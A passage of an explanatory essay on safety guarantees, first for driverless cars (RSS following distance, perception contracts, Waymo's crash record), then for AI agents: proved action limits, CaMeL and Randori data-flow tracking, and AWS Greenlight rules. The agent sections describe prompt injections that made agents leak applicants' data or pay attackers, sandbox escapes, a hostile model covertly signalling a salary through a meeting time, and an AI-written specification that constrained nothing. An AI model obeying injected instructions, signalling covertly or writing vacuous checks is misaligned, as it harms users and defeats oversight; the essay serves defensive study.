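RSS extends this to a whole journey by requiring a *proper response* whenever the gap falls below d. The car may accelerate at up to a during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that starts with a safe gap can't hit the one in front until the gap becomes unsafe, and the proper response then prevents the collision. This argument, like the one about the thermostat, can be repeated for as long as the car drives.

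RSS also works in heavy traffic, because a car can calculate its limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. This approach could fail if RSS also required cars to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because a car between two others might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The rule suits runtime enforcement. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a backup takes over from the ordinary driving software and carries out the proper response whenever the gap is unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the mathematics more strictly, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the following-distance rule prevents collisions. It also uses a translation method that carries the proof over to the compiled code.

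One step of the 2017 proof assumes, without saying so, that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder. If the two braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4, the formula gives a gap of zero. But the rear car gains 0.75 m on the front car before it reacts, and another 1.1 m before it has slowed to the front car's speed. With no gap, it would hit the front car, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the front car's. The paper adds a formula for this case, which gives a gap of about 1.9 m here.

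### Eighteen metres short

If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², its braking distance rises from 55.1 to 73.5 m, and the safe gap from 40.4 to 58.8 m. The proof is still valid, but a car that keeps a gap of 40.4 m is now 18 m too close. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h.

The front car will often brake less hard in the wet too, but the rear car can't count on that. Koopman and colleagues point out that the two cars' tyres don't follow exactly the same path. In snow, the front car may brake in tracks that other traffic has cleared while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

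Koopman and colleagues also describe how hills and bends reduce braking, and either could reduce it as much as the rain does. Suppose grip limits the rear car's braking to 4 m/s² on a flat, straight road.

- On a one-in-ten downhill slope, gravity takes away about 1 m/s², leaving 3.
- On a bend with a radius of 150 m, the tyres need 2.7 m/s² of grip just to turn the car at 20 m/s. Turning and braking forces act at right angles, so about 3 m/s² is left for braking.

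Worn tyres, hot brakes and puddles can further reduce how hard a car can brake. The front car may also stop faster than expected, because its owner has fitted better tyres or a boulder has fallen in front of it. Conditions can also change during an emergency stop, so figures that were right when a car started braking may be wrong by the time it stops.

Intel, Mobileye's parent company, paid for this analysis and employed one of its three authors, so the list of difficulties doesn't come from hostile critics.

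### Who chooses the numbers?

An obvious response is to choose cautious numbers. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under a range of conditions. The table uses their distances for a front car that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The last column is a simple calculation of how many five-metre cars could pass in one lane per hour if every car kept that gap.

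| Rear car's braking | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m | 1,980 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 70.3 m | 1,200 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 m | 860 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 338.2 m | 260 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 695.3 m | 130 |

A single setting that is safe on ice would therefore cut a road's capacity by more than 90% on a dry day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise the same trade-off. Raising b_max makes the assumption about the front car safer, but with no limit on b_max the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Over-approximation limits usefulness here as it did for the DNA synthesiser, which had to refuse some orders, although a car can measure far more of the information it needs.

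Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small regions, such as flat dry road at 54 to 56 miles an hour, or hills with patches of ice. Engineers would prove a safe gap for the worst case in each region, and the car would switch between these gaps as conditions change. It might switch to the gap for icy roads before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if nobody has seen ice there.

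They admit that this might look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere, and to some extent it is. The car can still choose the wrong region, and then the proof doesn't apply. But the doubt is now mainly about whether the car has chosen the right region, which engineers can test directly. They can also drive a real car through the worst case in each region. The approach works less well for hazards that a car can't observe. If cars assumed that every parked vehicle hid a child about to run out, traffic would never move, so the choice of region, and therefore the guarantee, has to depend partly on a judgement of how likely such a child is.

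Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers, since these determine what one driver may assume about another. The engineering body IEEE did part of this in its standard 2846. According to IEEE (2022), the standard defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving. Developers choose the values themselves. A companion guide, which IEEE (2025) lists as a recommended practice, describes ways to find suitable values for a given scenario.

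Two manufacturers can therefore choose different values for the same assumption. In the first example, a company that expects the front car to brake at no more than 6 m/s² would keep a gap of 32 m, and one that allows for 10 m/s² would keep 45 m. Both would have a valid proof. A passenger told only that a car "follows the standard" doesn't know which of these gaps it keeps.

### Seeing the car in front

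The formula also assumes that the distance and speeds put into it are correct. In practice, the rear car estimates them from cameras and other sensors, usually with neural networks, and these estimates contain errors.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with this through redundancy. If at least two independent subsystems can detect every object, each needs only moderate reliability. If each missed something dangerous in about 3 of every 100,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could check each subsystem with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But the combined rate holds only if the subsystems fail independently. Programs written by separate teams have turned out to fail on the same hard cases, and thick fog or an oddly shaped vehicle could cause more than one sensor to miss a danger.

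Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, takes a different approach. His team assumes that the car can be kept safe if it sees perfectly, then works out how much error its perception system introduces. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles an hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

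A *perception contract* states the limits on perception error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a function M that takes the vehicle's true state and gives a set of possible readings. The set must contain every reading the perception system could produce in that state, within a stated range of environments. It must also be small enough for the controller to keep the vehicle safe whichever reading in the set it receives.

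The same idea applies to the following distance. Suppose the contract allows an error of 2 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the front car's speed. A reading of 20 m/s could then mean a true speed of 19 m/s, which raises the safe gap from 40.4 m to 42.8 m. The distance error adds another 2 m, so the car must keep a measured gap of at least 44.8 m. The neural network remains a black box, but allowing for its errors adds only 4.4 m to the gap.

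Mitra's team have built such contracts for lane keeping and for landing aircraft. Each proof assumes that the network stays inside the contract, and the team have only what Mitra calls a statistical guarantee that it will. This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because a network makes a measurable error in every camera frame, so evidence about the usual size of its errors builds up much faster than evidence about crashes, which are rare. But the evidence covers only the weather and lighting in the data. And if the network misses a vehicle completely, adding extra margin to the gap won't help.

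In January 2024, Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing drones on aircraft carriers, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft that year. Neither company seems to have published flight results. The 2026 paper describes a method that uses contracts in reverse. It starts with a reading, finds all the true states that could have produced it, and uses a "risk heuristic" to choose which one the controller should act on. This could make a car more careful when a reading is ambiguous, but the method still depends on the contract being right.

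### The driving record

Someone deciding whether to take a driverless taxi could ignore all of this and look at how often such taxis crash. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes crash figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
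|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo compares its taxis with everyone driving a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and raises the human rate for injury crashes because roughly a third of them are not reported to police. The comparison includes all Waymo collisions, whoever was at fault. In the most serious category, Waymo's taxis had about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

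These are the company's own figures, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result in a preprint. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had.

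In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5. These results show that a car that rarely breaks the first rule can still be hit. They don't test RSS, because Waymo bases its claim to be safe enough on a safety case and uses the record as a check after release.

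Teoh and colleagues themselves warn that a lower crash rate than people does not make a car "safe", because the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports other critics, who say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. However, a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's taxis with recent models only and found 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo took part in that study, but the crash types also suggest that emergency braking is not the main reason for the improvement. The biggest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Front-to-rear collisions, where emergency braking should help most, fell by only about half.

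The objection about empty cars is harder to dismiss. A taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injuries. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, though they probably explain some of it.

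Infobae also reports Koopman's view that such dashboards can work as public relations, playing down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A crash rate does leave these out, along with roads where the cars haven't driven enough. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, and a passenger couldn't have learned about that problem from the table.

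### What each kind of evidence can show

The record has a great advantage over the RSS proof because it tests everything at once, including the sensors, the brakes, the maps and the way people actually drive. The proof can't show that one of its assumptions is false, for example because the road is wet. But if a false assumption gets people hurt, the crash rate goes up, even if nobody knew they were making that assumption.

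But a driving record is only informative about events that happen often enough to count. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo had only three, that could still be luck, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well about one time in seven. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, and they estimate that showing this by driving would take 30 billion miles, about 110 times Waymo's total.

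They add that any change to the driving software would mean starting again. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, which is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the last, but the record can't establish that the next one will be. Simulation doesn't fully solve the problem, because a simulator that accurately predicts one version's crash rate may still be wrong about another. The new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

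A proof about following distance, by contrast, applies to a new version from its first mile, and to emergencies that no car in the fleet has met, provided the new version keeps the gap and the assumptions hold. On present evidence, Waymo's record is a good reason to trust its cars more than an average driver, at least to avoid injuries on the streets where they already run. The RSS proof alone is not as good a reason to trust any particular car, because a buyer would still need to know which numbers the manufacturer chose and how often they are wrong.

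Driving records can help answer that last question much sooner than they can settle the number of deaths. Each time a fleet's cars record another car braking, engineers get evidence about b_max without anybody crashing. If the fleet recorded 3 million emergency stops and none was harder than 8 m/s², its engineers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one emergency stop in a million is harder than that, as long as the stops were a fair sample. The figure would hold only for the kinds of road and weather in the records. The cities in Waymo's figures get hardly any snow, so the company would have to measure again before relying on such numbers in a snowy city.

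## A proved limit on an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model attached to a framework, a program that turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file, sending an email or running another program. The framework determines the *action interface*, the fixed set of actions available to the agent. The agent can affect things outside itself only through these actions, just as a driverless car can affect the road only through its steering, accelerator and brakes.

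In *Containment Verification* (May 2026), Moon and Varshney proved limits on what PocketFlow, a small framework, lets an agent do, without assuming anything about the model. To their knowledge, this is the first such proof about an agent framework. They compare the result to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

### A model that might ask for anything

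Most safety methods for agents depend on an assumption about the model, for example that training gave it good aims or that its written reasoning matches what it computes. Moon and Varshney point to experiments in which such assumptions failed. In one, models with hidden bad behaviour still had it after standard safety training.

Their own method needs no such fact. They used the programming language Dafny, in which a programmer can declare a procedure, state its return type, and leave its body empty. The verifier must then allow for every value of that type. Moon and Varshney represent the AI as an empty procedure that returns a value of type "action". PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action.

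An office agent might be allowed to read files in the /office folder, use a calendar tool and a translation tool, and take at most 20 steps.

| The model asks to | The framework |
|---|---|
| Read /office/minutes.txt | Reads the file |
| Read /bank/passwords.txt | Does nothing |
| Use the calendar tool | Runs the tool |
| Use a payment tool | Does nothing |
| Take a 21st step | Does nothing |

The proof covers every row that anyone could add to this table. It holds whether the model asked for the passwords by mistake, because of a hostile email or as part of a plan. A far more capable model would still have to return one of the same possible actions, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve. The proof about seL4 likewise required no assumptions about the helicopter's camera software. Undecidability isn't an obstacle either, because the framework only compares a request with a folder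 name, a list and a counter, and never has to judge an arbitrary program.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) describes the conditions that should hold before and after each step of an agent's work and checks that the steps fit together. Such a proof can cover whether the agent does its job properly, but it relies on assumptions about how the model carries out each step. Moon and Varshney's proof holds whatever the model does, even if it fails completely at the job, so it can't show that the agent does its job properly.

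### The theorem and its conditions

At step i, the framework is in some state sᵢ, the model asks for action aᵢ, the framework produces an event eᵢ (such as reading a file, or doing nothing), and the state becomes sᵢ₊₁. A policy Π sets out which combinations are acceptable. The theorem is that, for every possible sequence of actions,

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i.

In words, whatever the model asks for and in whatever order, the framework never produces an event that breaks the policy.

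This result has two main conditions. The first is *refinement*, which connects an abstract description of the framework, containing little besides the policy, to a detailed description of how PocketFlow's main loop chooses and carries out each step. The proof must show that the two descriptions start in matching states, and that every step of the detailed one matches a permitted step of the abstract one. A run of any length then stays within the policy, by the same step-by-step reasoning as for the thermostat. Dafny checks all of this.

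The second condition is *effect exclusivity*. Everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the action interface and appear in the model as an event. Dafny can't check this condition, so whoever installs the agent has to make it true.

For PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney proved three limits:

- The agent reads files only inside a chosen workspace.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
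- It takes no more than a set number of steps.

Even these simple limits need careful reading. In the published theorem, the first limit requires the text of each file's path to begin with the name of the workspace folder. But on an ordinary computer, a path that begins in one folder can lead to another, for instance through a shortcut, so a path could satisfy the theorem while the file lay outside the workspace. To rule this out, another part of the system has to work out where each path leads before the framework checks it.

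The theorem also concerns a version of the loop written in Dafny and compiled into Python, not the ordinary PocketFlow code. Anyone relying on it must also trust the compiler and the small piece of code that converts the model's raw text into an action. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled version on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

### A specification that constrained nothing

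Writing the two descriptions and the proof by hand would be slow, so Moon and Varshney had Claude models do it. But an AI that can see the program may write a specification that merely describes what the program already does, and any program satisfies a description of itself. To prevent this, they used an "information barrier". The AI that writes the safety property sees the action interface and a standard template, but not the program.

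Each specification then has to pass three automatic checks. Dafny must be able to read it within 30 seconds. The proof must fail when its central claims are removed, since otherwise the specification requires almost nothing. The proof must also fail when another AI inserts a plausible mistake.

Moon and Varshney tried this on two small agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. They ran each agent with and without the barrier, for four runs in total. Every specification passed all three checks, and Dafny completed every proof. Verifying each path through an agent's program took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Producing the specifications and proofs took much more computing, from 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per run.

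Yet some of the specifications written without the barrier did not constrain the action they were meant to limit. The document agent was supposed to open only documents on an approved list, but the template had places only for files and tool calls, not for documents. The AI that could see the program identified this mismatch and left the template's record of tool calls permanently empty. The specification required every tool call in the record to be approved, and an empty record always meets that requirement. The proof was therefore valid but did not limit which documents the agent could open.

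With the barrier in place, the AI recorded each opened document as a "tool call", so the rule did apply, although the name was misleading. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each record can contain something. This would catch an empty record, but not a rule that monitors the wrong thing.

Developers can make that second mistake without AI. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a monitor that looked for a message's destination in fields with names such as "recipient", "to" and "email". The email tool in a standard test used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the monitor missed the addresses. Testing with one forbidden document or recipient could expose either mistake.

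### Outside the boundary

Effect exclusivity can fail in many ordinary ways. The agent may have network access that its developer forgot about, or the operating system may contain a flaw. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly ten years and let a program gain powers it should not have had. They recommend running the proved framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage if something gets round the framework.

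A sandbox can fail too. In 2026, several developers' agents reached real systems from test environments that the developers believed were isolated. Separate evidence is therefore needed that a sandbox is isolated, and it should come from people who try hard to break that isolation.

Moon and Varshney argue that a gap between the specification and the running system leaves an audit trail, and that engineers can repair the gap however capable the model is. They are right, but a more capable model is more likely to find the gap before the engineers do. The actual risk then moves closer to the earlier bound, b + P(A fails), which stays the same.

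The proof also doesn't cover the content of the agent's writing. The office agent could put a false meeting summary in the calendar, or flatter a manager into a bad decision, using only permitted actions. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation because judging them requires interpreting the words. They leave these to methods that work on the model itself.

### An office agent that breaks no rules

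Suppose the /office folder contains a list of salaries, and clients can see the company calendar. A manager asks the agent to arrange the annual pay reviews. The agent reads the salary list, then books a meeting called "Review Ana's salary of £41,000". Every client can now see what Ana earns, even though the agent read a file inside its workspace, called an approved tool and used only 2 of its 20 steps.

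*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty with agents. A failure may result from a series of decisions that each looked reasonable, with no single faulty step.

A policy in Moon and Varshney's scheme can refer to the framework's state, so it could forbid the agent to use the calendar after reading the salary list. That would keep Ana's salary private, but it would also stop the agent from arranging the reviews. Someone also has to think of the rule beforehand. An agent with 30 tools can use them in 900 ordered pairs and 27,000 ordered triples. Most of these are harmless, but finding the others requires knowing what each tool does and facts such as who can see the calendar.

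A better rule would follow the salary figure itself and let the agent book any meeting that doesn't reveal it.

### How CaMeL follows the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits an AI agent's actions, mainly to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. One language model receives the user's request, but not the contents of files or messages, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts facts from it, but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The system checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

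In the salary example, CaMeL would work like this:

1. The first model writes a program that reads the salary list, finds Ana's entry and books a meeting.
2. The interpreter labels the list as readable only by the manager and the personnel department.
3. The second model extracts Ana's salary, which keeps the label.
4. The program puts the salary in the meeting's title, so the title gets the label too.
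5. Clients can read the calendar, so the policy blocks the booking.

A title that used nothing from the list would pass. If the list contained a hidden instruction to email it to a stranger, the instruction might fool the second model, but that model could only return a wrong value. It could not add an email to the program, which the first model had already written.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any of it runs. A security team could require, for example, that an agent never disconnects a computer without approval, or that it eventually closes every incident report it opens. Software explores every path through the program. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends it to the first model as a counterexample, and the model tries to repair the plan. The check assumes that a loop could repeat any number of times,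 so it may reject some safe plans. It also needs a complete plan in advance, so it cannot be used on an agent that decides each step after seeing the last one.

### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL came without a proof that its labels are always right. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases where the labels are wrong. In one, a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich, and changes the note only if the customer's secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the note, so the note keeps its public label. Anyone who sees it then learns something about the balance.

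Garby and colleagues then built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter with a machine-checked proof. The theorem is roughly that changing a secret cannot change the probability of anything an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. It holds for every program written in their language, including programs that a language model generates while the agent runs. Like Moon and Varshney's theorem, it therefore doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it limits flows of information instead of individual actions. It still assumes that someone has labelled the sources correctly and put checks in front of the sensitive tools.

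Even if each agent is correctly protected, a team of them may not be. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction. Two agents safely handled it as data, but one of them included it in a message to the third, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

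They proved that, under mild assumptions, any team of such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. To fix it, they send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests of 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9% succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the separate channels.

AI agents can also leak information together while each stays within the limits proved for its own actions. Suppose one office agent may read salaries and send messages to a second agent, which may edit the calendar. The first can send the salaries to the second, which can then write them in the calendar where other people can see them.

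### What the protection costs

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents in which some of the material contains hidden prompt injections. They gave each agent 16 tasks, three times each. These are the shares of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| System | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without its data policies | 66.7% | 70.8% |
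| CaMeL with its data policies | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |

With so few tasks, the margins of error are roughly 20 to 27 percentage points. The results for Randori and for CaMeL without its policies are too close to tell apart, but the policies appear to reduce CaMeL's performance substantially.

The benefit looks small in comparison. Without its policies, CaMeL still keeps its two models apart, and only 5 of 622 completed attacks got through. With the policies on, none of 588 did. The policies are still needed because AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker would concentrate on whichever ones still worked.

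CaMeL also left many tasks unfinished in other tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed fewer than half. All three sets of results come from papers presenting rival systems, so the test settings may not have suited CaMeL. The Kairos system completed 85.1% of tasks, about as many as an unprotected agent, and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. But on more open-ended tasks, an agent under attack completed 37.1% with Kairos and 55.5% without it.

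Part of this drawback should shrink as models improve, because writing a complete program before seeing any of the data is difficult and stronger models are better at it. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies, it lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest.

Better models won't remove the remaining drawback, because some tasks require the agent to rely on material from untrusted sources. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. Randori can do this because its program may *endorse* a value, which means declaring it trustworthy. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, successful attempts out of 48 fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. With endorsement allowed, Randori let through 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both replaced the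 file with a request to pay the attacker, and a proof about data flow doesn't establish whether a bill is genuine.

### Four actions or a command line

Moon and Varshney's guarantee is stronger when the action interface is narrower. Suppose a developer adds a tool to the approved list that passes any text to the computer's command line. The framework would still call only approved tools, but the new one could delete files, connect to the internet or write and run new programs. It could also read files outside the workspace without using the framework's read action. The guarantee would then do little more than limit the agent to 20 commands. To restore it by checking each command, the developer would again have to judge arbitrary programs.

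Yet much of a programming agent's usefulness comes from the command line, which lets it do things the developer never planned for. A narrow interface removes that flexibility. *The Same Zero* reports a test of a filter that limits an agent to tools chosen in advance. No attack succeeded in 576 runs, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, down from 86.6% without the filter. In a 2025 paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this loss. Their designs limit what agents can do to "prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

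In his October 2026 paper, Foster gives the best argument for proving things about the interface anyway. A direct proof that an open-ended agent is safe would have to cover every plan it might produce, which may be impossible, or possible only for a property too weak to be meaningful. He would instead enforce the important rules in a small mechanism outside the agent, so that "the verification burden then falls on the small mechanism, not the open-ended generator."

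Moon and Varshney's results support Foster, since Dafny needed only seconds to check each path. But the mechanism stays small only while the rules are simple. Checking a tool against a list takes a few lines of code, but tracking a salary through every step of a program takes a whole interpreter, which is where CaMeL's leaks were. Foster also separates what an agent can do from what it has authority to do. An agent that can send emails is not entitled to send them for every purpose, and a list of approved tools records only what the agent can do.

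For a file-reading agent in a well-tested sandbox, Moon and Varshney's proof is a good reason to trust that the framework will not call an unlisted tool. To justify trusting the office agent with salaries, the developer would need to change the interface. The developer could replace the calendar tool, which accepts any title, with one that accepts only an employee and a time and always uses the title "Meeting". The agent could then still arrange the pay reviews, but it could not put a salary in a title or add an agenda. A hostile model might still signal Ana's £41,000 salary by booking her meeting for 4.10, so the developer might let the manager choose the times.

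## A commercial service that sells proved limits as grounds for trust

Moon and Varshney proved three limits on a small research framework. A bank or an airline has far more rules, mostly in documents written for people. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, wants to turn such documents into limits that an AI agent cannot break. Le Goff reports in *AWS Greenlight veut empêcher un agent IA d'agir avant les vérifications obligatoires* that AWS announced the service, called Greenlight, on 1 December 2026. It is still in preview.

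AWS sells Greenlight as sufficient grounds for trusting an agent, not just as a filter. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes the AWS announcement as saying that agents using Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". Many companies are likely customers because they don't trust their agents and have staff approve what the agents do. According to Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026), this approval takes away part of the benefit that companies wanted from agents.

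### From a company handbook to a blocked call

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how the service works:

1. Greenlight denies the agent every tool and network destination, and the company's team decides which to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
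3. Automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, looks for rules that conflict. It also looks for paths to anything outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team reviews the rules. Before accepting a change, it can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block.
5. Software outside the agent checks each tool call against the approved rules and blocks any call that breaks one. This happens either in AgentCore Gateway, which sits between agents and their tools, or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox.
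6. The team can later supply records of what the agent did, and Greenlight proposes new rules for it to approve.

Before the agent runs, the search for conflicts and forbidden paths produces a proof about the rules. Checking each call is runtime enforcement, which works whatever call the model generates, as in PocketFlow.

AWS has used automated reasoning on its own cloud for more than a decade. One tool checks whether any combination of settings leaves a customer's stored files open to the internet. This record is good evidence for the technique, but much of what companies ask of their staff lacks the exact meaning that "open to the internet" has.

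Enforcement also has to cover every route to the outside world. AWS says the Gateway's rules apply to tool traffic routed through it. Since Greenlight blocks network destinations by default, an agent should have another route only if somebody opens one or the sandbox has a flaw.

Rules drafted from logs may repeat the mistakes of the system they are meant to check, a risk Moon and Varshney tried to avoid by hiding the program from the AI that wrote its specification. If an agent has been giving refunds without checking receipts, a model that learns from its logs may treat this as normal practice and leave out a rule about receipts. The team then has to notice that the rule is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong one.

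### One request or a whole history

AWS had sold a simpler version for a year. In December 2025 it announced Policy, a feature of its AgentCore platform that checks each tool call at the Gateway. Teams could already write rules in ordinary language, such as one blocking any refund above $1,000, and Policy translated them into Cedar, a language that evaluates one request at a time.

Cedar rules are easy to analyse because the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before. But an agent barred from refunding $1,500 could still make two refunds of $750. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about what the agent has already done. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses a customer-service agent at a bank as its example.

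| Rule in the bank's document | What the Dogwood rule examines |
|---|---|
| Refunds only between 9 am and 5 pm, and only up to $2,500 | The clock and the amount |
| No transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified for that account in the past 15 minutes | Results of earlier calls |
| No transfer that would take the past 12 hours' total above $50,000 | The sum of the amounts requested |
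| At most three attempted refunds on one account in an hour | The number of requests |
| A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval in the past 30 minutes | The amount and the results of earlier calls |
| No dispute report may contain a Social Security number | The report's text, using a separate detector |

The last rule is less exact than the others because it relies on the detector's estimate of how likely the text is to contain such a number. The rule blocks the report if that estimate is 0.2 or more. If the detector misses a number, the report goes through even though Dogwood has applied the rule correctly.

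Some rules can't be written in the language. Dogwood cannot require an agent to act in a customer's best financial interest, because that isn't a condition on any particular action. It can block a report but cannot remove the sensitive part of it. It has no calendar of weekends or bank holidays, and it cannot add up actions across separate sessions.

In AWS's own example, the bank's document limits transfers to $50,000 in 12 hours, but the Dogwood rule counts only transfers in the current session. Two sessions could therefore move $50,000 each within 12 hours, breaking the bank's limit without breaking the Dogwood rule.

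Rules about past events also depend on an accurate record. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the operator must be able to trust the timestamps and authenticate the events. Anyone who could insert a false "identity verified" event could get a transfer approved.

The more serious drawback is that Cedar's automated-reasoning tools did not work on Dogwood's rules about history, at least in August. AWS had argued that this approach can scale only if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, but for these rules it had given up the tools that made them easier. The Gateway enforces Dogwood rules, so Greenlight's rules about the order of actions are presumably Dogwood rules there. Yet in UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, AWS vice-president Shawn Bice says that Greenlight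 should make it possible to check every combination of actions within a specified model. AWS may have built a new analysis since August, or Greenlight may analyse a simpler model of the agent's tools, but launch coverage doesn't establish which.

AWS translates the bank's identity rule, for example, as a permission, so that the agent may make a transfer if it has verified the caller. Dogwood blocks anything that no rule permits, so the translation works as long as no other rule permits transfers. Suppose the bank later adds a rule that permits transfers of up to $100 between a customer's own accounts. The agent could then make those transfers without verifying anyone, although each rule looks correct when read alone. A search through all the rules at once could find this problem, but a person reviewing them one by one could easily miss it.

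### A thousand steps

AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued for Greenlight by saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps gives a success rate of about 35%, ITWeb reports. The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%, if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job. Garman's figure is calculated from an assumed error rate, though TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* treats it as the actual reliability of agents. Agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, which would raise the figure.

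Greenlight blocks only errors that break a rule. If the rules catch a share s of the errors, the chance that a run contains no undetected error is

(1 − 0.001 × (1 − s))¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Share of errors that the rules block | Chance of no undetected error | Chance of at least one blocked step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0% |
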